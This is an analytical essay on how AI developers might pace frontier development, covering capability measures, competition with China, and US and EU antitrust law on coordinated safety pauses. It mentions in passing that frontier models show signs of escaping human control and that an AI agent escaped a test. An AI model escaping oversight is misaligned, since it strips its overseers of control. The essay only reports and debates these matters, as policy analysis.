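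Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, replied for the company on December 4 by publishing its own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan wants to work on shared measures but sees three drawbacks in this one. *Exploring Perplexity and How to Pace the Frontier* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes them in full.

The first objection to a limit based on loss is that loss fails to capture much of what makes a model capable. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks it practises, and this has brought large gains with almost no change in loss. OpenAI's own numbers support the objection. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar loss, although almost three years of progress separate them. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90 percent acceleration in its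 index of capabilities to April 2024, when OpenAI's loss was barely moving, so a limit based on loss alone would have missed it.

The second drawback Kaplan identifies is that a company can make its loss look worse without weakening the finished model, for instance by moving some material from pretraining to a later stage. Companies can also manipulate indexes of what models can do, but this is harder. The third drawback is that if a rule limits only pretraining, companies will do more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. This last drawback seems the most serious, because a rule that pushed companies towards riskier methods could leave people worse off than no rule.

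Average loss per token is also hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a 100-word passage equally well, each with a total loss of 90. If one splits the passage into 130 tokens and the other into 180, their average losses per token are 0.69 and 0.50. The second model looks far closer to the limit although it predicts no better. Dividing total loss by the number of characters would remove this distortion, as long as an evaluator ran every model on the same hidden text.

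Kaplan thinks computing power is a much worse measure than loss, though it is the obvious alternative because chips are physical and can be counted. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, so a limit set at that level would not have applied to them. He writes that better methods have contributed more than extra computing power to recent gains in capability, though computing power is perhaps still the most important resource for research.

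A rule could instead limit how much computing a company uses to make AI more capable, which is the quantity that matters in Gan's model, but it is hard to define which work counts. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, observe that the simplest definition would count everything an AI company does. They prefer to exempt some kinds of safety work, product development and outside use of models. They would treat doubtful cases as capability research because, they argue, companies will relabel such research as exempt work wherever they can. Some useful safety work would therefore fall under the limit.

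Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests tracking how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26 percent of the company's research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. That figure comes closest to measuring what worries Amodei, but it relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and another company could define "led" differently.

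None of these measures could support a binding limit by itself, but a combination might, if loss served as an early warning, tests measured what the finished model can do, and an evaluator could inspect the records of several companies. It is encouraging that OpenAI and Anthropic have each published figures they used to keep secret. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing showed competitors where OpenAI stood, but thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed that.

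### Would China catch up?

The most common objection to slowing down is that Chinese developers would not. Amodei accepts much of this objection. Berkowitz quotes him as writing that democracies can slow down only as far as the lead of American companies allows, because Chinese projects would then pull ahead. That lead may be shorter than the extra year or two he hopes to have to work on alignment. If it is six months, coordination among democratic countries can add at most six months. The rest has to come from an agreement with China or from a longer lead, which is presumably why Amodei wants both talks with Beijing and continued controls on chip exports.

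The length of the American lead depends partly on computing power. Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has about 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy for the same work. The estimate compares only two sites, but a gap that large suggests that if American companies slowed down briefly, Chinese companies could not easily overtake them.

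Kaplan's findings weaken that reassurance. If recent progress has come mostly from better methods, and some frontier models needed fairly little computing to train, then a developer with far fewer chips could close the gap by discovering or copying those methods. But an American slowdown would probably also slow competitors that learn from the answers of American models, because new models to learn from would appear less often.

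Berkowitz wrote in September that nobody in China was having a similar moment of doubt. That was less true by November, when *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026). The essay warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human control and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival, though it doesn't commit the Chinese government to anything. The White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes, but a hotline is much less than a limit that each side can verify.

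The China objection is therefore strong against a long pause by American companies alone, but much weaker against a delay of weeks or a few months. It is also no reason to reject embedded evaluators, who can do most of their work without slowing anyone down.

### Who would gain, and who should decide

Sacks's charge of regulatory capture rests on an old pattern, in which established companies ask for rules that newcomers can't afford to follow. Karpf makes the same kind of complaint about Amodei's proposals. The plan's limit on the most capable models would tend to shrink the leaders' advantage, because it binds them first and gives everyone else time to catch up. Its requirement to host evaluators, however, falls more heavily on small companies, unless it applies only to those near the frontier.

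A limit on releases alone would be the most suspicious design. The leading companies could keep their best models for their own research while their customers waited, and they would face less pressure to cut prices or spend money on the next version. The measurements that Anthropic and OpenAI propose are better in this respect because they cover training and research inside the company.

The objection that companies should not be setting the pace at all is harder to answer. A slower pace delays treatments for people who are ill now, and Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. A faster pace exposes people to dangers they did not choose. Amodei accepts that society must have a say in how people use the technology, and his November essay asks for legislation. But the companies negotiated the Accord with the White House, and Congress did not vote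 on it. The UN Guiding Principles recommend that joint industry initiatives give the people affected a way to complain when a signatory breaks its word, but none of the Accord's four layers does so.

Elected politicians have had chances to decide the pace of AI development. Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing for a compulsory pause before Amodei's essay appeared, and both companies' home legislature could have set a limit. Trump preferred to let the companies police themselves. Until a government acts, the pace will either be chosen by a few executives or result from their rivalry, and voters will not have chosen it in either case.

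## How US antitrust law treats safety agreements between rivals

If a few executives at rival companies agree on how fast to develop AI, they may be breaking the law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains someone, so courts apply the ban only to unreasonable restraints. A judge reviewing safety coordination between companies would first decide whether they had made an agreement. If they had, the judge would then decide whether to consider their reasons for it.

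### What counts as an agreement

A company that decides on its own to slow down doesn't break Section 1, even if all its rivals slow down in the same month. OpenAI's training pauses and Anthropic's six-week delay were lawful under this rule if each company decided alone.

The leading case is *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007). Telephone and internet customers sued the big regional phone companies, which had stayed out of one another's territories. The head of one company had said publicly that moving into a neighbour's territory might earn a quick dollar but would not be right. The Supreme Court ended the case before the customers could demand internal documents, because each company had its own reasons to stay in its territory and the complaint contained no facts suggesting an agreement.

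But companies can make an unlawful agreement without signing anything or even meeting. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema chain sent eight film distributors the same letter, which named all eight recipients and asked them to make competing cinemas charge a minimum price. The Court found a conspiracy without direct evidence that the distributors had talked to one another, because each knew that the others had received the same request and that the plan would work only if all of them took part.

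A public call to slow down, followed by public assent from rivals, falls somewhere between those two cases. Courts also treat a company's action as a sign of conspiracy if it would hurt the company unless its rivals did the same, and a pause fits that description. In June 2026, Anthropic said it would slow down if others verifiably did so. If they accepted, a plaintiff could quote that offer to show that Anthropic's restraint depended on theirs, though the offer itself was not an agreement.

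### The per se rule and the rule of reason

Once there is an agreement, how courts judge it depends mostly on its type. Under the per se rule, courts condemn certain agreements between rivals without hearing any justification. These include agreements to fix prices, divide up markets or restrict output. The plaintiff has to prove only that the companies made the agreement.

Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which weighs harm to competition against benefits to competition. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement harms competition in a particular market. The companies can respond by showing that it also benefits competition, and the plaintiff can then try to show that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefits. Plaintiffs lose most of these cases, usually at the first step, so the choice of rule often decides the result.

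Output restrictions fall under the per se rule because they do the same damage as price fixing. If every oil company agrees to pump less, the price of oil rises even if they never agree on a price. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, describes a coordinated pause as this kind of agreement, since competitors promise one another to stop developing and releasing products.

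An exception comes from *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984). The NCAA, which runs American college sport, had limited how many football games could appear on television. This was plainly an output restriction, but the Supreme Court used the rule of reason because some industries can't offer a product at all unless competitors agree on certain things. Teams, for example, have to agree on the size of the field and the number of players before they can sell a game. The NCAA still lost, because teams didn't need a limit on broadcasts in order to play football. The exception only gives companies a chance to justify their agreement.

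Courts may also use the rule of reason for an "ancillary" restraint, one that is reasonably necessary to a larger joint project. For example, two developers that test a model together could probably agree not to publish a shared flaw until both had fixed it. A pause with no joint project behind it is a "naked" restraint, which does not qualify for the rule of reason under this doctrine. The American Antitrust Institute, or AAI (2026), has recommended that federal agencies clarify the doctrine in any new guidelines.

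### Who can sue, and what a company can lose

The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission, state attorneys general and private parties, including customers, can all bring civil antitrust cases. Felstead points out that private parties bring most antitrust suits, so a federal promise of leniency only partly protects companies. The states are also independent of federal policy. According to *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities for Competitor Collaborations*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, state attorneys general want to keep the rule of reason for useful collaborations that go beyond naked restraints, without special treatment for particular industries.

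A private plaintiff who wins collects three times the actual loss, plus lawyers' fees, and each company in the conspiracy is liable for the whole sum. If an agreement reduced the value of 20 million subscriptions by $1 a month for a year, the loss would be $240 million and the damages $720 million, about four days of revenue for Anthropic at its third-quarter rate. Business customers spend far more and could claim far more. But years of litigation, the exposure of internal messages and the risk that a court forbids the agreement probably deter companies this rich more than the damages do.

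Only the Justice Department can bring criminal charges. The maximum penalties are ten years in prison and a $1 million fine for an individual, and a $100 million fine for a company, though a court can impose a larger fine if the gain or loss was large enough. In practice the department mostly prosecutes secret agreements on prices, bids and markets. It is unlikely to charge executives over a publicly announced safety agreement, but the risk could still deter them from making one.

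### The argument that competition is dangerous

Defenders of a pause would naturally tell a judge that racing makes AI unsafe. The US Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), which concerned a professional code that forbade engineers from competing on price for a job. The society argued that price competition would lead to inferior work and endanger the public, because engineers would spend less time on each design if clients chose the cheapest bid.

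The Court called this defence "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It held that Congress had already decided in favour of competition, so a judge applying the rule of reason could not ask whether competition was bad in a particular industry. The Court did not find that cheap engineering was safe, and the engineers could take their concern to the legislature.

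This is a bigger obstacle than the per se rule, because it applies even if a court agrees to hear the companies' reasons. Under the rule of reason, courts count benefits to competition, and preventing deaths does not automatically qualify. The Court has kept to this position since. In 1986 it ruled against dentists who had jointly refused to send X-rays to insurers, despite their claim that they were protecting patients. In *NCAA v. Alston* (2021) it again held that a restraint's social purpose did not entitle it to special treatment.

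The engineers' ban covered simple jobs as well as dangerous ones and protected their own fees, while a pause could be limited to AI models that fail a test. Felstead adds that a court might be more lenient with a monitored pause because the risks of frontier AI are catastrophic and fall mostly on people outside any transaction. Harm to outsiders doesn't distinguish the cases, though, since a badly built bridge also kills people who never hired the engineer. The larger danger from AI is a better argument for leniency, but *Professional Engineers* gives a judge little room to consider the size of the danger.

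### The carmakers who delayed together

An older case illustrates why courts might be right to distrust companies that cooperate on safety. In January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association. The carmakers had run a cooperative programme on air pollution since the 1950s, sharing research and giving one another free use of their patents. AI developers propose similar arrangements today.

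The government alleged that the companies had also agreed that none of them would install pollution controls before the others were ready. It alleged that in 1964 they agreed to tell California they could not fit exhaust controls before the 1967 models. That summer California approved devices made by outside firms, so state law would require controls a year earlier, on the 1966 models. The carmakers then found they could fit their own devices in time.

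The companies settled in the autumn of 1969 without admitting anything, so no court tested the evidence. The settlement barred them from restraining one another's work on pollution controls, required them to license the patents free of charge, and restricted their joint statements to regulators about emission standards.

If the allegations were true, the carmakers' joint programme to reduce pollution made the air dirtier, because a carmaker that expects no rival to cut pollution first loses nothing by waiting. AI developers could delay an expensive safeguard in the same way, such as the new monitoring that came with OpenAI's August pause. If they agreed to adopt it only when every member was ready, none would adopt it until the slowest company was ready.

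The carmakers' case is a weaker precedent against a pause, because the carmakers allegedly delayed the protection while they kept selling the product that caused the harm, whereas a pause delays the product until the protection is ready. But outsiders can find it hard to tell the two apart, and the companies would describe either one as cooperation for the public good.

### The best legal case for a safety agreement

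A company that wants to defend an agreement has to explain how it helps competition. The most promising argument relies on the law on technical standards. Competitors write standards together for products such as electrical wiring and screw threads, and courts usually judge these under the rule of reason because buyers gain from products that are safe and work together. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court said that such standards can help competition if they rest on objective expert judgment and the procedure prevents members with an interest in stifling rivals from biasing the process. The steel companies in that case lost after packing a meeting with new members to keep plastic wiring conduit out of a national code.

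A safety standard could also help customers, who mostly can't tell which AI model is safer. If every model had to pass the same test and publish the result, developers could compete on safety for the first time. *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation* develops a related argument for a code of ethics that would forbid AI engineers from building unsafe systems. To have a chance of getting the rule of reason, the code would have to:

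- come from a professional body, like those of doctors and lawyers;
- avoid any direct effect on prices or output;
- correct a market failure, such as customers' inability to judge the work.

The paper describes this argument as plausible but does not claim that it would succeed. The second condition is the hardest to meet, because a code that stops engineers from building a model also stops their employer from selling it.

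A developer could also invoke the *NCAA* exception by arguing that a disaster at one company might lead governments to shut down the whole industry, so companies need a common limit to keep selling AI at all. This argument is hard to maintain while AI is selling so well without such a limit. A court would want evidence that the market was about to close, and a judge might still say that the companies should ask Congress to act.

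These arguments work much better for a minimum safety standard than for a limit on the pace of development. An agreement not to sell models that fail an independent test resembles an electrical code, which keeps faulty products off the market but lets sellers release good ones as fast as they like. An agreement to train less holds back good models along with dangerous ones. Amodei's plan and the "common limits" proposed by OpenAI's chief scientist both include limits of this second kind.

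### Eight forms of cooperation, from safest to riskiest

Antitrust risk depends mainly on whether companies limit what they sell and whether they do so by agreement. The table assesses the main proposals on both points, following Felstead's analysis for those he covers and the cases above for the rest.

| Form of cooperation | Legal risk | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| A legal duty to pause | Almost none | Companies are obeying a law, not one another |
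| Publishing safety research | Very low | Each company can decide alone |
| Reporting incidents to one another | Low | It limits nobody's output, unless the reports reveal plans or prices |
| Testing each other's models | Low for released models, higher for unreleased ones | A tester may learn what a rival will launch and when |
| Common standards | Moderate | Courts usually apply the rule of reason, but a standard can shut out competitors |
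| A mutual auditor | Fairly high | One company's failed test stops the others' work |
| A contract to pause | High | Rivals agree directly to restrict output |
| A joint refusal to sell for a given use | High | Courts may treat it as a group boycott |

Companies can lawfully exchange information until it helps them charge more or produce less. Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026) describes a case in which turkey producers allegedly shared confidential price data through the company Agri Stats and used it to cut the supply of birds. The Justice Department filed a statement in the case in March 2026 but took no position on who should win. An account of how an AI agent escaped from a test has little in common with price data. A developer still worried about antitrust liability can publish the account instead of sending it privately to its rivals.

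Joint testing is harder to judge when the models are unreleased. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may have limited their joint testing in 2025 to public models because they feared antitrust scrutiny. Companies would reduce this risk by letting testers see the model but not the launch plan, and by keeping them away from the staff who set prices. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) argues that with the right procedures, joint work between AI developers can benefit consumers as well as build trust. A statute on joint research also requires courts to judge many contracts of this type under the rule of reason, though not those that restrict sales.

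Felstead thinks most cooperation short of a pause would probably survive in court. Madhavi Singh, in a 2026 article for ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication on competition, is less confident. She examines Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave more than 40 companies exclusive access to its Mythos model to find and fix flaws in important software. She argues that even this defensive project could violate Section 1, because the members privately share technical information and best practices, which could lead them to act alike. They can also secure their products before their competitors can. For example, Google could use Mythos to protect its browser while smaller browser makers waited.

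Singh's second objection would be stronger if the members had decided together whom to exclude. A company may generally decide on its own who can use its model, and Singh describes Anthropic as the company that formed the group. Her first objection applies to almost any private safety group, including the Frontier Model Forum. Both Singh and Felstead would want to know what the members exchange and whether outsiders can get it on fair terms.

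Common standards carry the same risk of exclusion on a larger scale. The Mercatus Center, a research centre that favours free markets, argues that coordination on standards and safety testing should ordinarily be judged under the rule of reason. That seems right as a general approach, but the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI could still lose an antitrust case under that rule if its tests kept out open models without a good technical reason. The companies modelled the authority on a brokerage organisation that works under a federal statute and a federal supervisor, but so far it has neither.

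Developers that each sign only with a mutual auditor may still be found to have an agreement with one another. Lawyers call this arrangement a hub and spokes, and it becomes a conspiracy when the spokes also agree among themselves. Inside Class Actions' *California court dismisses hotel algorithmic price fixing claims* (2025) reports on a suit against six hotel companies that used the same pricing software. The judge found that their common use of it was not enough to support the claim. But a hotel could buy that software whether or not its rivals did, while a developer would accept the auditor's terms only if its rivals accepted them too, and one developer's failed test would then halt another's work. Felstead thinks an independent auditor with objective tests gives companies a respectable argument for the rule of reason, and that a direct contract to pause is much more vulnerable to an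 antitrust challenge.

A joint refusal to sell AI for mass surveillance, for example, would address the problem that an agency turned down by one company can go to another. It would also resemble a case that the Supreme Court decided in 1990. Lawyers who represented poor defendants in Washington had together refused to take new cases until the city paid them more. The Court applied the per se rule, although the lawyers said that better pay would improve their clients' defence. AI companies that gave up revenue to protect people's rights would be more sympathetic defendants. They might also claim the free-speech protection that the Court gave in 1982 to a civil rights boycott of white merchants in Mississippi. But those boycotters were customers protesting against discrimination, not competitors of the merchants.

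A legal duty to pause removes most of the antitrust risk, because a company that obeys a statute isn't conspiring with anyone. Encouragement from officials doesn't give the same protection. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court said that oil companies had no immunity for a scheme to prop up prices just because the government had known about it. The White House Accord creates no legal requirements, so its signatories can't rely on it to protect an agreement to slow down.

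Felstead observes that a pause needs commitment, notification, verification and consequences for cheating to work, and that a plaintiff would use these same features to prove an agreement. A vague understanding is safer in court, but it gives the companies little reason to trust each other.

### Asking the government together

Competitors may jointly ask the government for a law, even one that would hurt their rivals or customers. This protection is called the *Noerr-Pennington* doctrine, after two Supreme Court cases of the 1960s. In *Noerr*, railways ran a publicity campaign for laws against long-distance lorries. Their aim was to damage a competing industry, but the Court ruled that the Sherman Act did not apply to an attempt to influence legislation.

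Frontier developers can therefore meet to draft a bill that limits how fast they develop AI, and lobby for it together, but they can't jointly adopt the limit while they wait for Congress to act. The protection does not cover sham petitions, such as baseless lawsuits filed only to burden a competitor. It also did not protect the steel companies in *Allied Tube*, because they had tried to influence a private association, even though many governments copied its code into law. Influencing the Standards Authority would probably count as private conduct too.

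### The subscribers' lawsuit

On September 18, 2026, six days after Amodei's essay on slowing down, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI (Musk's AI business) and Google in federal court in Northern California. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the plaintiffs pay for Claude, ChatGPT, Grok or Gemini and want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. They live in Florida and California, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*.

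They say the companies reached their agreement mostly on September 12, when Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly supported Amodei's proposals within hours. They trace it back to July, when senior staff at several AI companies signed a statement that acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. The alleged harm is that subscriptions will be worth less because progress will be "slower than competition would otherwise produce".

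The subscribers object to rivals who "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". They don't object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, warned that AI could "kill us all" if private agreements between profit-seeking companies controlled its safety. Both sides in the case therefore say that AI could be catastrophic, but they disagree about whether rivalry or collusion makes a catastrophe more likely.

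The companies had not replied publicly when Huamani wrote, but they will probably begin by denying that there was an agreement. The executives' statements set no limit or date. Amodei had written that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", which suggests that he didn't think the companies had already made a deal. Each company also had its own reason for caution. OpenAI had paused some training in August, before the essay appeared. As in *Twombly*, a judge could conclude that the companies had responded separately to the same events.

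The subscribers' best reply is that the executives publicly issued and accepted an invitation, much as the film distributors accepted one by their conduct in 1939. They can also quote Altman, who welcomed a federal framework but wrote that "we do not believe we need to wait for an antitrust exemption". A plaintiff would read that as a plan to go ahead together, although Altman was talking about giving people confidence in the companies' safety, which could mean only admitting evaluators.

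The July statement is poor evidence of a conspiracy because it asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development. Companies have the right to make such a request jointly, and the subscribers accept this. The subscribers may still be able to use the statement to show that people at the companies wanted a slower race and thought no company could slow it alone.

Harm may be even harder to prove. The subscribers sued within a week, before any slowdown could have affected what they were paying for. Their subscriptions have probably improved since then, because the companies have kept releasing new models. To win damages, the subscribers would have to show how good the products would have been without the alleged agreement. To get an order stopping the agreement, they would have to show only a real threat of loss, which is easier to prove.

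The companies may also try to keep the case out of court, since OpenAI's terms have required most American consumers to settle disputes by arbitration. In a related suit, ChatGPT users claimed that Microsoft had harmed them by making OpenAI use only its cloud computing. A federal judge in California refused to send the claims to arbitration but dismissed the antitrust claim, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*.

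If the case got past these obstacles, the companies would have to defend a slowdown on its merits, and the precedent of *Professional Engineers* would count against them. They have a better chance of winning earlier, by showing that they never agreed to slow down. They can make that defence only because the September 12 statements committed them to so little. If they adopt common limits on training, the next plaintiff could attach the text to the complaint as evidence of an agreement.

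No ruling in the subscribers' case had been reported by early December 2026. The companies can ask the judge to dismiss the case on the complaint alone, which is how *Twombly* ended. If the judge refuses, the subscribers could demand the messages the four companies' executives exchanged around September 12.

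## Making safety cooperation lawful, and the case against an exemption

A company that wants to avoid a lawsuit like the subscribers' can try to settle its legal position before talking to its rivals. American law offers several ways to do this, and Congress is considering another. They differ mainly in whose lawsuits they protect against. A favorable letter from the Justice Department makes a suit by the federal government unlikely, but a state attorney general or a subscriber can still sue, and only a statute can stop them from winning.

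| Route | What companies submit | What they get | What exposure remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business review letter | A full description of a planned arrangement | The Justice Department's present intention to sue or not | States, private plaintiffs, a later change of mind |
| FTC advisory opinion | Much the same | The view of the commissioners or their staff | States, private plaintiffs, withdrawal of the advice |
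| New collaboration guidelines | Nothing | A general account of how the agencies judge cooperation | States and private plaintiffs, since guidelines don't bind courts |
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | A notice within 90 days of signing | The rule of reason, and single instead of triple damages | Ordinary lawsuits, and no cover for limits on output |
| Security exemption (the Schiff–Banks bill) | Nothing for sharing information, a written notice before a pause | A complete defence, if they can prove their purpose | The cost of proving it, and foreign law |
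| Wider exemption | Whatever Congress requires | Immunity for whatever it covers | Foreign law |

### Asking an agency first

To get a business review letter, companies write to the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, describe an arrangement they have not yet started, and hand over the relevant documents. The division can say that it has no present intention of suing, warn that it might sue, or decline to answer. The request and the answer normally become public, which helps customers and competitors watch for abuse but also gives private plaintiffs a description of the agreement in the companies' own words.

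The procedure has worked for urgent cooperation between rivals. In July 2020 the division told Eli Lilly and five other drug companies that it would not challenge their plan to share information about factories and raw materials for Covid-19 antibody treatments. The companies had promised not to exchange prices. During the pandemic the division aimed to answer such requests within a week, though a reply normally takes months.

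An agreement to test unreleased models would suit this procedure. Early in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic got as far as a draft contract for a milder version, which they could have submitted. A pause would suit the procedure less well, because the division could promise not to prosecute one but can't change the per se rule, which a court would still apply in a private suit.

Advisory opinions from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) work in much the same way. The commissioners answer questions that are new or important, and their staff answer the rest. If the commissioners later withdraw their own advice, they won't pursue a company that relied on it in good faith, provided the company gave them all the facts and promptly stops the conduct, but they don't promise this for staff advice.

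The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller says in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate about exemptions suggests. He is probably right about testing and accident reports. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reports that a senior American official wanted to hear more about possible collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem. Requesting a letter would at least make the companies write down what they want to do.

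### Guidelines that the agencies have yet to replace

Until December 2024, companies could also consult general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which the Justice Department and the FTC had issued in 2000. Under the guidelines' "safety zones", the agencies would not normally challenge a collaboration whose members together held no more than 20 percent of the market, or a joint research project if at least three comparable projects existed outside it. The agencies withdrew the guidelines because they considered them outdated. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner and now the FTC's chair, voted against the withdrawal.

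The agencies opened a public inquiry into new guidance in 2026. They were still revising the guidelines in July, according to *The Prompt* (2026), in which the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, America's largest business lobby, asked antitrust experts what the new version should cover. News reports up to early December mention no draft.

Reviving the old safety zones would do little for frontier developers. The combined market share of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would almost certainly exceed 20 percent, and a joint project between them might leave fewer than three comparable projects outside it. A useful safe harbour would have to depend on what the companies do together, not on their size. Felstead wants the agencies to state that they will judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. Such a statement would reassure company lawyers and might persuade some judges, but it would not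 bind them, and the next administration could withdraw it.

### Joint research under a 1984 law

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives companies firmer protection because it binds the courts. Congress passed the first version in 1984, after supporters argued that the threat of lawsuits was holding back American technology. If companies in a joint research project send both agencies a notice with their names and the project's aims, anyone who later sues over the project can recover only the actual loss. A summary of the notice appears in the *Federal Register*. If an agreement cost subscribers $240 million, the companies would owe them that amount, plus lawyers' fees, instead of $720 million. Courts must judge the project under the rule of reason even if the companies never sent a notice.

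Felstead thinks the act's definition of a joint venture is broad enough to cover well-drafted safety projects, such as a shared test for dangerous capabilities. But the act excludes agreements to restrict output and most restrictions on what members may research outside the project, and a pause restricts both output and outside research.

Since 2004 the act has also covered organisations that write technical standards, if their procedures are open, balance different interests and allow appeals. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI might qualify. The protection would cover the authority but not the participating companies, so Google or OpenAI could still owe triple damages if they used the authority to shut out a competitor.

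Congress could amend the act to let companies limit output when doing so demonstrably reduces a risk. Felstead would tie these limits to specific events, such as the discovery of a dangerous capability, and make the process transparent, temporary and open to review. The amendment would keep courts from applying the per se rule to a pause. Congress would probably also have to tell judges to count safety as a benefit, because under *Professional Engineers* they can't excuse a restraint on the grounds that competition is dangerous.

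### A bill to exempt security cooperation

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempts private companies from antitrust liability when they exchange information about cyber threats for security purposes, and they do not need to ask permission first. Felstead sees some merit in the argument that the act already covers some research sharing between AI developers, but thinks Congress should say so expressly. According to Legis1, Congress had extended the act only until September 30, 2026, so it is not a secure basis for a permanent arrangement.

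In July 2026 Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced a bill that follows this model. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would exempt two kinds of cooperation:

- Sharing: companies could exchange information or assistance about a listed security risk, in good faith and without telling the government.
- Delaying: companies could agree to delay or limit the training, testing, release or use of AI to reduce such a risk. They would first have to send the Justice Department a written notice that described the risk and the scope of the restriction.

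The second part would make a coordinated pause lawful in the United States. Companies could start as soon as they had sent the notice, without the department's approval. The exemption would also cover state antitrust laws that are consistent with federal law, because the bill uses the 2015 act's definition of antitrust law.

The sponsors have drawn little attention to this. *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) presents the bill as a defence against Chinese espionage and does not mention agreed delays. It lists endorsements from Google, the conservative Heritage Foundation and several AI safety groups. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, one of those groups, argues that companies would "lose the excuse for staying silent" about threats. That is a good argument for the first part of the bill, since companies have blamed antitrust law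 for secrecy that the law mostly doesn't require.

The exemption is narrow. A company would have to prove in court that it acted in good faith and that any purpose other than safety was insubstantial. Plaintiffs could still sue, and because the defence depends on facts, a judge often could not dismiss the case before the companies had handed over their internal messages. Those messages might show mixed motives, since a pause also saves money and relieves pressure on prices. A company could lose its defence if an executive had mentioned these benefits in an email.

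The list of risks is also limited to theft by hostile states, help with biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber weapons, damage to critical infrastructure, loss of human control, AI that improves itself dangerously, and unauthorised access to models. It leaves out most of the human rights harms blamed on competition, including sexual images and discrimination. Four developers that jointly refused to supply AI for mass surveillance would probably not be protected.

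The bill is loose in other respects. The department would have to keep companies' notices secret, so customers might never learn of a pause that affected them. The exemption has no end date. The ban on price-fixing, market division and boycotts that Senator Banks's office describes applies only to the part of the bill about sharing information. Under the other part, a price-fixing agreement would still fail the purpose test, but a joint decision to cut off a customer might pass if the companies could show a security reason.

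The Attorney General could ask a court to stop an agreement if the companies failed to prove their purpose, or if the agreement would probably increase AI security risks overall. The government might use the second ground against a long pause, arguing that the pause would let Chinese developers take the lead.

An earlier version gave the agencies more control. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), which Representative Bob Latta offered in June, companies would notify the FTC as well as the Justice Department. Either agency could end the exemption by determining that the companies were acting in bad faith or unreasonably harming competition. This would protect customers better, but companies could hardly rely on an exemption that an agency could end without going to court.

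Latta and eight other representatives from both parties introduced a companion bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), which went to the Judiciary Committee. Earlier in the year, senators had also secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). News reports up to early December do not show that any exemption had become law.

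### A version with officials in the room

American law already has an exemption that could cover a supervised agreement. Under the Defense Production Act, the law that Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic, the president can invite companies to make "voluntary agreements" when conditions threaten national defence. The Attorney General must first find that nothing less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose. Officials take part in the meetings and keep a record, and companies that follow the approved plan have a defence against antitrust suits. Each agreement expires after five years unless the government renews it. The government used this procedure for medical supplies during the pandemic in 2020.

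It is uncertain whether slowing private AI research would count as helping national defence, although the act's definition of defence includes protecting critical infrastructure. The legal argument is easiest to make for an agreement to contain AI agents that attack computer networks. The Trump administration could probably use the procedure to allow some supervised cooperation without waiting for Congress.

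### The European route

An American exemption would not protect frontier developers in Europe, where they also sell. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, points out that companies have nobody in Europe to ask for a waiver. They used to notify the European Commission of their agreements and request approval, but since 2004 they have had to judge for themselves whether an agreement is lawful. If they judge wrongly, the Commission can fine each company up to 10 percent of its worldwide annual turnover. Anthropic's maximum fine would be $6.8 billion, based on its annualized third-quarter turnover.

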